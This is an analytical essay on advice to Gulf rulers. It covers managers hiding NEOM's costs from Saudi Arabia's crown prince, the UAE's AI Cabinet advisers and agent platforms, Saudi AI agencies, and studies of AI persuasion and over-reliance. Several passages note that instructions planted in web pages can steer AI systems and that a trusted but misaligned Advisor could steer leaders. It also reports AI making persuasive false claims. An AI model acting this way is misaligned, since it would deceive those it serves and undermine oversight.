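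In January 2021 the crown prince announced The Line, a car-free city 100 miles long. The design began as a chain of low-rise communities and gradually became two parallel towers as tall as the Empire State Building. A Financial Times investigation from late 2025, based on more than 20 anonymous interviews, partly explains the change. According to Middle East Eye's *The Line*, which summarizes the investigation, a planner said the crown prince insisted on a height of 500 meters and a width of 200, despite guidance that 100 meters would be more feasible. The planner also said somebody had told the prince very early on that a high-speed train could get from the airport to the coast in 20 minutes, and from then on he wanted one.

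His staff also tried to guess his tastes. They brought in a designer of Marvel films because they knew he liked those films, and the designer came up with "the chandelier," a glass building more than 30 stories tall that would hang upside down from a steel bridge. Gizmodo's *Saudi Arabia’s Dystopian Futuristic City Project Is Crashing and Burning* quotes a Financial Times report in which one architect recalled telling The Line's executive director that the chandelier could start to swing like a pendulum, break off and fall into the marina below. The chandelier was still in the plans in March 2025.

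### What managers reported upward

The Wall Street Journal's *What Went Wrong at Saudi Arabia’s Futuristic Metropolis in the Desert*, from March 2025, gives the fullest account of the finances. Executives planned to build 10 miles of The Line by 2030, which meant building three times the office space of Midtown Manhattan in a decade. Former employees said planners made this look affordable by assuming that The Line would cost less per square foot than tall towers in Riyadh. Some managers refused to sign documents vouching for the schedules, but the work went ahead. Thom Mayne, the original architect, wanted to warn the crown prince about the cost in person, but according to one former employee, NEOM executives turned down his requests.

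The crown prince had encouraged NEOM to judge projects by their internal rate of return (IRR), a common investment measure. It is the rate $r$ at which the expected income from a project, discounted year by year, exactly equals its cost:

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{R_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

Here $C$ is the cost of building and $R_t$ is the net income expected in year $t$. When $C$ rises, $r$ falls, and the sensible response is to build something cheaper or stop. But a planner can also restore $r$ by raising the income forecast, $R_t$.

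This happened at Trojena, NEOM's ski resort, according to an internal presentation that the newspaper saw. A review in the fall of 2023 found that costs had risen by more than $10 billion, which cut the IRR to 7 percent, below the target of about 9. Planners then raised the expected price of a night at a luxury campsite from $216 to $704, and of a room at a "boutique hiking hotel" from $489 to $1,866. This helped raise the IRR to 9.3 percent. Contractors' bids soon reveal a false estimate of $C$, but nobody can check the price of a night at a resort until it opens. The IRR, the crown prince's chosen measure, therefore gave him little protection, and an AI system using the same room rates would have calculated the same 9.3 percent.

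In the spring of 2024, members of NEOM's board received a "final draft" of an internal audit that ran to more than 100 pages. The auditors found "evidence of deliberate manipulation" of the finances by some managers. They singled out Antoni Vives, who had overseen the broad vision for NEOM and later ran the island resort of Sindalah. Before one important meeting, Vives emailed colleagues and consultants from McKinsey that "we must not proactively mention cost at all." NEOM had removed a Sindalah project manager who challenged the cost estimates. When an outside adviser refused to validate the resort's financial projections, McKinsey validated them. The auditors recommended looking further into possible conflicts of interest, because McKinsey both helped plan projects and validated them.

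Vives's lawyer said Vives had worked with total honesty and loyalty to the country's leadership. McKinsey said that any claim that it took part in manipulating financial reports was false, and that it was not responsible for Sindalah's integrated financial reporting. NEOM said it had improved its internal controls and that the project remained on track.

The cost figures in circulation vary widely in what they cover and how reliable they are:

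| Figure | What it covers | Source and status |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | All of NEOM, as first announced | Official starting budget, 2017 |
| $1 trillion | The twin towers of The Line | Rough estimate by a former planner, in The Business Standard |
| $370 billion | First phase of NEOM, by 2035 | Draft board presentation of summer 2024, seen by The Wall Street Journal; disputed by NEOM |
| $8.8 trillion | All of NEOM, by 2080 | The same draft presentation; disputed by NEOM |
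| Nearly $4 billion | Sindalah, at three times its first budget | Press report, in The Wall Street Journal |
| At least $50 billion | Money already spent on NEOM | Press figure from 2025; no official total |

The $8.8 trillion figure is more than 25 times the yearly Saudi budget. Many people have since repeated it as the price of NEOM, but it doesn't come from the audit. NEOM's spokeswoman said the newspaper had misinterpreted and misrepresented the figures from the presentation, but she would not explain how.

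### What the crown prince knew

Managers seem to have kept much from Mohammed bin Salman, but he heard some of the bad news. NEOM staff repeatedly urged executives to lower The Line to about 300 meters to save money. When the question reached the board in the spring of 2024, the crown prince "clarified the inappropriateness of reducing the height," according to the minutes, and told the board to find savings elsewhere. He may not have known the true cost of the extra 200 meters, but he knew that cutting them would save money.

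The Financial Times's sources thought the managers kept silent because of Mohammed bin Salman's attitude. The planner told the paper that people at the design exhibitions staged for him were afraid and repeated whatever he said. Another former employee said everyone knew the project would fail, and it was now a matter of "letting MBS down gently." NEOM said that The Line remained a strategic priority and that a development of such size and complexity would take generations.

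NEOM suggests what kind of advice the crown prince accepts. Advice to build lower failed even though it would have saved a great deal of money, while a remark about a fast train became a requirement at once. An adviser with hidden aims would have had little trouble getting them past NEOM's managers if he had presented them as part of something the prince already loved, but he would probably have had much more trouble talking the prince out of something. NEOM isn't itself a case of capture, since no single adviser is known to have steered it for years and the grand aims were the crown prince's own.

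### How far NEOM has been cut

*Saudi Arabia's The Line Drastically Scales Back Its Ambitions* (Schulman, 2024) relayed an April 2024 Bloomberg report that only 1.5 miles of The Line would be ready by 2030. NEOM officials kept saying in public that the project "has never been scaled back" (EnterpriseAM, *Progress on The Line gets ink*). By March 2025 they were hoping to open half a mile by 2034. In January 2026 the Financial Times reported that a year-long internal review was nearly complete and that the crown prince now had a "far smaller" NEOM in mind (cited in The New Arab, *Saudi Arabia to scale back flagship NEOM project*, 2026).

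The review ended with nearly all work on the showpieces halted. *Saudi's NEOM halts work on The Line until after 2030* (Martin, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the decisions, that NEOM had put off further work on The Line, new investment in Trojena and the tourist developments on the Red Sea coast until after 2030. NEOM now expects at most 100,000 residents by 2030, down from the 1.5 million it once envisioned. It still plans to spend about $3 billion on Oxagon, its port and industrial city, where it hopes to attract data centers. In October 2026, two sources told Reuters that Saudi Arabia had also shelved The Line's World Cup stadium indefinitely (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi Arabia shelves 2034 World Cup venue NEOM Stadium*).

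Most of this comes from unnamed sources, but a company filing confirms one large cut. The South Korean builder Hyundai E&C disclosed in March 2026 that it had lost a contract for 12.5 kilometers of tunnels under The Line, which was worth about $1 billion to a three-company consortium. It attributed the loss to a change in the client's plans, according to Segye Ilbo's *쪼그라든 네옴 사업에 중동 수주 뚝* (2026) ("Middle East orders plunge as the Neom project shrinks").

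The Saudi leadership does cancel projects. It has also suspended the Mukaab, a giant cube planned for Riyadh, and stopped funding the LIV Golf league after putting in $5 billion. The finance minister, Mohammed al-Jadaan, said in 2025 that the government would defer or cancel projects "without blinking." The Independent's *Saudi Arabia ‘scales back plans for 100-mile desert megacity’ after spending concerns* reports that another official admitted at an investment forum in Riyadh that the government had "spent too much." NEOM has also not been typical of all Saudi economic policy. *Vision 2030 in the Home Stretch* (Leber 2025) credits the crown prince's reform program with undeniable progress toward an economy that can live without oil, but finds that it lacks accountability.

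The delay is harder to defend. Bloomberg published the trillion-dollar estimate in 2022, yet the crown prince was still refusing to lower the towers two years later, and construction of The Line stopped only in late 2025. According to Martin, growing budget deficits, disappointing foreign investment and doubts about feasibility forced the government to rethink. Courtiers can't easily hide a deficit, and they can't order foreigners to invest. A mistaken decision that cost little money in its first years, such as giving an unreliable system access to police files, would produce no such warning.

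Officials still avoid calling any of this a failure. Yasir Al-Rumayyan, the governor of the PIF, said in April 2026 that The Line was no longer a priority but denied that any project had been canceled. The president of NEOM's planned research university has moved to another initiative, and all official references to the university have disappeared. Experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Dream of Neom U dies amid doubts over desert megacity plans* (2026) expect it to "quietly fade away." Ending projects this way saves the ruler embarrassment but makes it harder to establish publicly who gave him bad figures.

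### Courtiers, consultants, spies and the press

A Saudi ruler has sources besides the managers of his projects. The closest is the royal court, which handles his papers and audiences. Khaled al-Tuwaijri, who headed it under King Abdullah, was reputed to decide who could see the king. King Salman dismissed him on the day he took the throne and gave the post to Mohammed bin Salman, who therefore had early experience of what a gatekeeper can do. Little is public about how the crown prince's aides choose what he reads. People with enough standing can sometimes reach a ruler without going through his gatekeeper. Relatives and bankers reportedly did so when they turned King Salman against the Aramco listing.

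Foreign consultants have a reason to please the ruler because they want the next contract, though they should be franker than courtiers, since they can go home if he is displeased. The Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the fees, that McKinsey's fees at NEOM had exceeded $130 million in a single year. At Sindalah, one adviser refused to approve the projections, but this had little effect because managers could turn to another firm. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check the consultants' work. In 2024, McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group and two other firms told a US Senate subcommittee that their staff in Saudi Arabia could face prison if the firms handed over records of their work for the PIF.

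The intelligence services could in principle tell a ruler what his ministers won't, but they depend on him too. In October 2018, Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the kingdom's consulate in Istanbul. Saudi prosecutors said the team decided on its own to kill him, then falsely told the deputy intelligence chief that he had left the building. US intelligence agencies concluded that the crown prince had approved the operation, which he denies. If the agencies are right, the prosecutors' account hid what the crown prince knew. After the killing, King Salman put the crown prince in charge of overhauling the intelligence service.

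The Saudi press is no substitute, because its journalists can't safely contradict the crown prince. At least one former NEOM employee who criticized the project went to jail in Saudi Arabia, according to The Business Standard. The main disclosures about NEOM's accounts came from American and British reporters. The crown prince can read their work, but an aide can easily dismiss it as foreign hostility. Saudi newspapers can praise a retreat once he has ordered it. *From Neom to wartime logistics, Saudi Arabia has learned to pivot* (2026), an opinion piece in Arab News, commends the kingdom for changing NEOM "decisively" and without treating the original blueprint as sacred.

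### The UAE's closed record

Far less is public about what advisers tell the rulers of the UAE. No leaked audit or set of board minutes comparable to NEOM's shows how officials in Abu Dhabi report bad news. The formal routes, such as Mansour bin Zayed's Presidential Court and ministerial council, are known, but knowing them does not show whether the papers sent through them are candid. The UAE's press is no freer than the Saudi press to contradict its rulers, which may be one reason so little has come out.

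The Saudi evidence is not a reliable guide to what the UAE's president hears. His brothers have their own staffs and can compare what they learn, so he may hear more than Mohammed bin Salman does. Or his officials may hide as much as NEOM's managers did and have kept it from reporters.

There is some evidence that Abu Dhabi's leaders listen to specialists and change course. Mohamed bin Zayed has for years hosted lectures by foreign scientists and executives for himself and other officials, although a lecturer has much less to lose by being frank than a minister does. Abu Dhabi also revised its plans for Masdar City, a zero-carbon district that it launched in 2006 and meant to finish by 2016. In 2010, after a review, the state company behind the project announced that completion would take until 2020 at the earliest. The announcement came much sooner after the launch than the Saudi retreat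 from NEOM did, but the financial crisis had already forced developers across the Gulf to cut back, and nobody has published what Abu Dhabi's rulers heard from their advisers before agreeing to the delay.

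## AI advisers and agents inside the two governments

The UAE has begun adding AI systems to the official channels that advise its ministers. It announced an AI member for the Cabinet in June 2025. In April 2026 it ordered half of federal government work to be moved to AI agents, and that September it launched 32 AI advisers for Cabinet business. Saudi Arabia has a powerful data agency and its own Arabic language model, but there is no public sign of an AI adviser in its Cabinet. Most of what outsiders know about either country comes from official announcements, which describe launches in detail but contain very little about how the systems are actually used.

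### From an advisory seat to 32 advisers

As a first step, Mohammed bin Rashid, the UAE's prime minister, announced alongside a government reshuffle that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the Cabinet, the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies from January 2026 (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade*). The system was to analyze their decisions in real time and give technical advice. Its advisory status suggests it would have no vote, though he did not say so in the statement.

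No public record shows what the system has done on any board since then. Officials haven't explained how it relates to the Cabinet AI Advisor, which they presented as new in September 2026. The Advisor may have replaced the earlier system in the Cabinet, and the federal boards may not have received theirs yet.

Under the larger order, issued on April 23, 2026, at the president's directive, the government is to move 50 percent of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years for "autonomous execution and decision-making" (WAM, 2026). Mansour bin Zayed oversees the work, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of Cabinet affairs, chairs the taskforce that carries it out. The same month, the prime minister renamed the Ministerial Development Council the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, with Mansour as chairman (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed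 bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council as Ministerial Council*).

The effect of the 50 percent target is hard to predict because the government has not published a rule for when a service counts as moved. An agent that reminds people to renew a license might count as much as one that decides whether they get it. A ministry could reach its target by automating its simplest tasks, which would give AI little influence over policy. It could also use AI to assess budgets and proposed laws, which the order does not rule out.

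The Arabic announcements sound milder than the English ones because they translate "agentic AI" with a phrase that literally means "assistant AI." Arabic readers may therefore picture a helper rather than a system that acts on its own.

The table sets each announcement against what was public about its use in late November 2026.

| Date | What the government announced | What is public about its use |
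|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | National Artificial Intelligence System as advisory member of the Cabinet and federal boards from January 2026 | No account of its work |
| April 2026 | 50 percent of federal sectors, services and operations on agentic AI in two years | Targets and training plans, but no count of services moved |
| September 2, 2026 | Cabinet AI Advisor | In use since launch, according to the government; no figures or examples |
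| September 2, 2026 | AI-supported system for issuing Cabinet decisions | Approved; no published rules |
| November 23, 2026 | Mira, an AI assistant for public services | Demonstrations by ministers; public rollout due from March 2027 |
| November 25, 2026 | FedAI, a shared platform for government AI | Ministries were connecting to it in October; 17 partner companies |

### How a proposal moves through the Cabinet AI Advisor

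According to WAM (2026), the Cabinet AI Advisor works for both the Cabinet and Mansour's council. A ministry's proposal, such as a rule for driverless taxis, normally goes to the council first and then, with the council's recommendation, to the Cabinet.

Its 32 specialized advisers estimate the rule's financial, economic, social and environmental effects and compare it with practice in other countries and with the UAE's national priorities. The National adds that the system links each new proposal to relevant past Cabinet decisions and makes a final recommendation. After ministers decide, the system is supposed to monitor around the clock how officials carry out the decision.

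The recommendations draw on "an approved set of inputs and sources," which is a sensible security measure. An AI system that reads the open web can pick up false claims or hidden instructions planted in a page to steer it, and an approved list keeps most of these out. But whoever approves the list also controls which facts the system can find, and the government has not said who approves it. An adviser restricted to ministry files and official statistics would have missed the foreign press reports on NEOM's accounts.

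Another weakness is that the same system serves both bodies, so one mistake can pass through two reviews. If the Advisor underestimates the cost of the taxi rule when advising Mansour's council, it will probably do so again when advising the Cabinet.

Follow-up could expose the mistake once real costs come in, but it could also miss it if the system that recommended the rule also judges whether the rule worked. Mohammed bin Rashid said in April that AI would "even evaluate results and introduce improvements in real time." Governments usually give that job to auditors who did not design the policy, because people tend to judge their own ideas generously. An AI system that overlooked a cost when it recommended the rule may overlook the same cost when it evaluates the result.

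### What a human must still approve

At the September session, the Cabinet also approved a separate system for issuing its decisions "within a governed framework, supported by agentic AI technologies." The stated aims were uninterrupted work and quick decisions. The English wording could mean that software issues decisions by itself.

The Arabic version suggests a more modest reading. In 24.ae's *32 مساعداً للذكاء الاصطناعي لدعم صناعة القرار الحكومي في الإمارات* (2026) ("32 AI assistants to support government decision-making in the UAE"), the word for system is *nizam*, which can also mean a set of rules, and the grammar of the sentence attaches the AI support to the governance framework. The Cabinet may therefore have approved new rules of procedure, under which officials use the Advisor when preparing and issuing decisions. Neither reading is certain without the text itself.

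The UAE's constitution still requires people to approve Cabinet resolutions and federal laws. A Cabinet resolution needs a majority of all the Cabinet's members, and the prime minister's side wins a tie. A federal law also goes to the Federal National Council for discussion, then needs approval from the president and the Supreme Council before the president signs it. An AI system has no vote at any of these stages, and the Cabinet can't change the constitution by adopting a procedure.

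A minister can meet these requirements without giving a decision much thought. The new procedure's emphasis on continuity suggests that it lets ministers approve items between meetings. If it does, a minister could read the Advisor's recommendation on a screen and agree to it without hearing a colleague object. Human approval of this kind would be a weak check on the system.

Sami Abdelnour, an AI specialist, told 24.ae that humans using the Advisor remain responsible for checking the inputs, weighing political and ethical questions, and answering for the final decision. Members of a government-run experts program told WAM (2026) that the system would not replace ministers' judgment. One of them, Sultan AlRaeesi, also said that its growing role needs clear rules on transparency, validation and accountability. None of these experts cited a published rule that requires ministers to use the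 Advisor as they described.

Officials have been more specific about Mira, the assistant for citizens, residents, visitors and businesses. Mira is meant to carry out whole transactions, such as renewing a passport or a family member's residence permit, from one conversation. Khaleej Times' *UAE to launch AI assistant Mira for government services in March 2027* (2026) quotes Mohammed bin Taliah, the chief of government services, as saying that Mira holds users' documents and submits them on their behalf. Some procedures may still need approval from the user or action by the relevant government body, according to an official guide summarized in Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI agent Mira can carry out govt services for you* (2026). For medical appointments, Mira can ask patients about their symptoms and write a summary, which a doctor then reviews. Less is publicly known about who confirms Cabinet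 decisions that the Advisor helps to prepare.

### Whose models run the systems, and who tests them

The government has not said which AI model runs the Cabinet AI Advisor, which company built it, or whether the 32 advisers run on one model or several. It has said more about FedAI, the shared platform federal bodies are to use to develop and run their agents. WAM (2026) reported on October 13 that Mansour's council had discussed connecting ministries to FedAI and rolling out agents in the next phase. Projects in "regulatory intelligence" and strategic government work were still under development. The Cabinet adopted the platform on November 25, according to The National.

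Two days later the government named 17 partner companies. The list in WAM's Arabic report includes G42 and three companies in its group (Inception42, Presight and Core42), the telecom operators Etisalat and du, and foreign suppliers such as Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Oracle, IBM and the Canadian model developer Cohere. Nearly a quarter of the partners belong to the group that Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs. OpenAI isn't on the list, but ministries could still get its models through Microsoft or Amazon, which both sell access to them.

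The Dubai newspaper Emarat Al Youm reported that federal bodies can use both commercial and open-source models through FedAI. They can host the open-source models on government-controlled infrastructure. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that the government's strategy calls for at least 90 percent of its agentic models and systems to run on secure government infrastructure. This helps keep confidential files inside the country, but it does not make the models more reliable, because a hidden flaw in a model remains wherever the model is hosted.

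G42 and Microsoft have offered products for this market. WAM's *Inception42, Microsoft move agentic AI from pilots to government, enterprise operations* (2026) describes a link between Catalyst, Inception42's system for building and running agents, and Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. Agents built in either system would work in the other, so an official could use a Catalyst agent inside Copilot. The companies tied the link to the 50 percent target but did not say that the Cabinet uses either product.

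Oversight seems to be the responsibility of a new federal body, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, which reports directly to the Cabinet. The prime minister approved it in July 2026 and appointed Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, as its chairman. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Unifies AI, Data and Cybersecurity Under New Cabinet-Level Authority*, the authority must speed up adoption and also develop safeguards, including standards for auditing models and testing them for bias. These tasks can conflict. If the authority found a serious fault in the Cabinet AI Advisor, it would have to report the fault to the Cabinet that launched the system, and its own chairman is responsible for spreading AI through government.

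No public announcement names an independent tester of the Cabinet AI Advisor. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi has researchers who could test it, but Zawya's *UAE Government announces strategic knowledge partnership with Mohamed bin Zayed University* describes the university's role as training federal staff.

Technology suppliers will do much of that training too. WAM's *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships* (2026) names nine companies that will teach employees to use agentic AI. Seven of them are also FedAI partners. The arrangement is practical because the companies know their products best, but civil servants trained by Microsoft or Presight may learn more about what agents can do than about when to refuse one.

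### Ministers graded on speed

The UAE's leaders have given officials strong reasons to adopt these systems quickly. During the two-year transformation, the government will assess ministers, directors general and agencies on their ability to adopt agentic AI, their speed in implementing the new standards, and their mastery of AI tools. A minister who delays a doubtful agent will be marked down at his next assessment, while the costs of a faulty one may appear much later or in another ministry's budget.

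The Presidential Court and the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs, two of the bodies closest to the leadership, have set higher targets for agentic AI than other government bodies. The Court intends to move 75 percent of its services to agentic AI, and the ministry 75 percent of its operations, services and specialized functions, Zawya reported in June. Both created awards for the three best agents that their staff build. The ministry also wants to spend less time preparing strategies, policies and legislation, so it expects agents to help write the papers that the Cabinet considers.

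The plans include some checks on hasty deployment. The April order called for a phased rollout based on continuous assessment of performance and impact, and the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs has scheduled pilot projects before full deployment. According to WAM (2026), by September the first phase had mainly produced training, a survey of government tasks and a list of priorities. Agencies that run honest pilots could still find that an agent isn't good enough and drop it.

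The strategy aims to halve the time that government operations take and to improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90 percent. Time is easy to measure, but the accuracy target is less clear. If 80 percent of a ministry's outputs are correct today, it cannot raise that share by 90 percent, because the result would exceed 100 percent. It could instead aim to remove 90 percent of its errors, which would reduce them from 20 in every 100 outputs to 2. To show that it had done so, it would need to count errors the same way before and after, and the government has published no baseline error count.

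Ministers have so far reported modest savings from AI. Sultan Al Jaber, the industry minister, said it had saved his ministry about 14,600 staff hours a year, according to The National's *UAE unveils government AI assistant called Mira to boost public services* (2026). That is the time of seven employees working about 2,000 hours each. It also equals exactly 40 hours a day for 365 days, which suggests the figure was estimated rather than measured. In November the ministerial council reviewed progress on AI projects at the government's annual meetings, but WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence & Development reviews national programmes* (2026) gives no figures for how often ministers use the Cabinet AI Advisor or follow its advice.

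### Could an AI adviser expose flattering reports?

An AI adviser might help a ruler whose subordinates hide bad news. It has no salary or career to lose, and it can judge a prince's favorite project by the same standard as any other. It can also compare a forecast with every similar one in the government's files within minutes. At NEOM, a system with the final bills for Riyadh's tall towers could have flagged the low cost estimate for The Line immediately and warned every board member. Managers would have found that warning harder to block than an architect's request for a meeting.

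Agents could also supply information that doesn't pass through a minister. If residents renew their permits through Mira, the government will have a record of how long each renewal took and how many people gave up. It could use that record to check a department head's claims about waiting times.

But an adviser that reads only what officials write will inherit their exaggerations. Suppose half of all large projects are on schedule. Managers of those projects always report that they are, and so do managers of 80 percent of the late ones. The chance that a project with a good report is really on schedule is then

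$$P(\text{on schedule} \mid \text{good report}) = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 0.56$$

If managers of late projects copy the style of punctual ones, analyzing the report alone cannot do much better than that. The AI adviser can improve on it by using a second source that the managers did not write, such as records of payments to contractors. In this example, payments look wrong for 80 percent of late projects and 10 percent of those on schedule. If the payments look wrong, the chance that a project with a good report is on schedule drops to about 14 percent. If they look normal, it rises to about 85 percent.

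The UAE is giving its AI agents more data, but perhaps fewer independent sources to check it against. In April the Cabinet adopted policies that make digital records the official source of core data on government services and have agencies collect each piece of data once, then share it. This spares people from submitting the same information repeatedly, but two agencies may no longer hold separate figures that someone could compare. For larger policies, officials still report on their own work. According to WAM, the progress reports that Mansour's council reviewed in late November came from the ministries and federal bodies.

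The Advisor's instructions may have the same effect. The Advisor assesses proposals partly by how well they fit national priorities, which the country's leaders set. This is a reasonable criterion for any government adviser, but it rewards a ministry for presenting its plan as part of something the president already wants. The people who configure the system also have careers to protect, and an official who was afraid to tell the prime minister that a flagship project was failing might be just as afraid to run a system that would report it to him.

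Ministers may nevertheless find the output more convincing than an official's report, because it comes without an obvious interest behind it. The number of advisers adds to the impression. Thirty-two advisers sound like 32 opinions, but advisers built on the same model and reading the same files will tend to make the same mistakes. Statisticians have a standard formula for how many independent judgments such a group is worth:

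$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of advisers and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. With 32 advisers and a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives about 1.9. It applies only when the advisers judge the same thing, such as whether a ministry's cost estimate is believable, but they often assess different effects of a proposal. Nobody has published the correlation for the UAE's system.

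The Advisor will probably be better at catching inconsistent figures in routine proposals than at challenging a project that a senior royal has adopted. The government could test this fairly easily by giving the system the original papers for old projects, some that went badly over budget and some that went well, and seeing whether it told them apart. It could also publish how often the Advisor has recommended against a proposal and what the Cabinet did next, but this is unlikely because the constitution makes Cabinet deliberations secret.

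Success would also create a risk, because leaders would have good reason to believe the Advisor over their ministers if it had caught the ministers exaggerating several times. A misaligned Advisor would then have much of the trust it needed to steer those leaders.

### Decisions outside the Cabinet

The Cabinet AI Advisor works on only some of the decisions that the UAE's leaders make. Recent agendas of Mansour's council have included telemarketing, genomics, food safety, tax law and the status of the Arabic language, along with weightier matters such as cybersecurity policy and the country's reserves of essential commodities. But Mohamed bin Zayed does not chair the Cabinet, and his brother Tahnoon is not a minister in it. No announcement connects the Advisor to decisions on war, intelligence or the investments of the funds Tahnoon controls.

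The June 2025 order doesn't close that gap because it covered the boards of federal bodies and government companies, while Abu Dhabi's largest funds belong to the emirate.

Some of Abu Dhabi's own AI projects involve the ruling family more closely. Khaled bin Mohamed already runs sessions of the emirate's Executive Council with an agentic AI platform. In November 2026, after he met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the emirate and the company signed agreements to integrate AI into fields including government and investment. The state oil company, ADNOC, also has an agreement with OpenAI. These arrangements could give AI a role in important decisions, but the announcements do not show that Khaled or anyone else has changed a decision on an AI system's recommendation.

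In early 2024, International Holding Company, which Tahnoon chairs, named an AI system called Aiden Insight as a non-voting observer on its board. The system, which G42 helped develop, is the nearest thing to a formal AI adviser in Tahnoon's own circle. The company said the system would analyze decades of business data, along with market and economic trends, to support the directors' discussions. The company has published no record of the system's recommendations, so outsiders cannot tell whether the directors rely on it or regard it mainly as good publicity for G42.

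### SDAIA, ALLaM and Humain in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has concentrated much of its government AI in SDAIA, the data and AI authority whose board the crown prince heads. King Salman created it by royal order in August 2019. It took over the National Information Center, which had run the interior ministry's data systems, and so gained access to records from across the government. Its best-known products include Tawakkalna, an app Saudis used for movement permits during the pandemic and now use to keep official documents, and software that helps monitor crowds at the hajj.

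Estishraf ("foresight"), a platform SDAIA built to analyze government data for decision-makers, comes closest to advice for the leadership. In 2020 the agency's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, said its analysis had helped identify more than 40 billion riyals (about $10.7 billion) in savings and extra revenue. No independent audit of that claim is public. If the figure is roughly right, SDAIA has shown that a central agency can find things in ministries' data that the ministries had not reported. But SDAIA's staff answer to the same crown prince as the ministers, and they decide which findings to send him.

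SDAIA also developed ALLaM, a family of language models for Arabic and English. The agency's researchers built several of the models by further training Llama 2, an openly released model from the US company Meta, on a mixture of Arabic and English text. This preserved the model's English and saved them from training a model from scratch, but those versions also began with behavior that came from Meta's training. IBM and Microsoft made ALLaM available on their cloud services in 2024.

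Humain has since taken over developing the model commercially. In August 2025 it launched Humain Chat, an Arabic-first chatbot that runs on a larger version of ALLaM. That October it presented Humain One, an operating system that lets employees give a computer spoken or typed instructions instead of opening separate programs. Earlier that year, it had announced plans with Amazon Web Services for a marketplace where Saudi government bodies could find AI agents. In July 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that the kingdom had added agentic AI to its national data platform.

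Ministries can evidently get these tools, but there is little public evidence of how they use them for policy. There is also no public sign that an AI system makes recommendations to Mohammed bin Salman, the Saudi Cabinet or the economic and security councils he chairs.

Such a system could still influence them without an official appointment. If an aide asks a chatbot to shorten a 60-page file for the crown prince, the summary can affect his decisions, and he may never find out that a chatbot wrote it. The UAE has a similar problem, or at least expects one. When WAM announced the FedAI partners, it described the platform as an alternative to the unregulated use of online tools. If a royal aide relies on such a tool, no authority has approved its sources, and the aide may be the only person able to notice that the summary left something out.

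## How far an AI adviser could move a ruler

An AI system whose analysis reaches a ruler influences him only if he decides differently because of it. No known experiment has tested this on a head of state or a minister. The evidence comes from studies of online volunteers, caseworkers, doctors and military cadets. It is stronger on how AI changes minds in a single sitting than on its effects over months.

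### Persuasion in a single conversation

The best evidence that AI can out-argue skilled people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, supported the research. In the first three experiments, each participant rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

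AI models from four developers moved people by about 13 points compared with the control group. Ordinary online workers moved them by 4.7 points and professional canvassers by 6.9. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition moved them by 8.3, even though they had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win £1,000. Then 43 of the debaters spent about eight more hours with a tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still lost to it by about 4 points.

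The AI's advantage came mostly from volume, with about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to the debaters' message length and writing speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. Their feeling that a partner had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were false.

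A ruler who reads a one-page summary of an AI's analysis is therefore in roughly the same position as someone talking to the slowed-down AI, which was about as persuasive as a coached champion debater. If he questions the system himself, he gets three times as many claims, and a minister beside him could not check them before the conversation moved on.

The fourth experiment measured behavior. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

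Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found no such effect in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Participants decided on a donation after discussing it with a chatbot, another person or nobody. They rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but their donations were no different. One likely reason is that Hackenburg and colleagues had instructed their AI to raise money, while this chatbot was there to give advice. If so, people can think highly of an AI adviser without following its advice, and the danger comes mainly from systems that argue for a particular outcome.

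Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. After four and a half months, they could no longer detect an effect on donations. So one conversation is unlikely to change a ruler's outlook for good. But a bad decision can outlast the persuasion behind it, because a signed contract remains in force until someone cancels it. An adviser he used daily could also repeat its case, though the researchers did not test whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect.

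### Advice to people who know their field

In a second group of studies, professionals had asked for an AI's help, as a ruler who consults an AI adviser does. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 45-question test given to 125 caseworkers who help people in Los Angeles apply for food aid and other benefits. Those who worked alone got 49 percent of the answers right. The rest saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers controlled how many suggestions were wrong. Nearly perfect suggestions raised accuracy by 27 percentage points. On the easy questions, meaning those caseworkers did best on by themselves, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds.

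The caseworkers also ignored much of the correct advice. On the hard questions they scored 65 percent with a chatbot that was always right, when they could have scored 100 by copying it. Their problem was more that they could not tell which suggestions to trust than that they trusted the chatbot too much or too little overall.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) similarly found that AI assistance made physicians more accurate but also led to false reliance on its advice.

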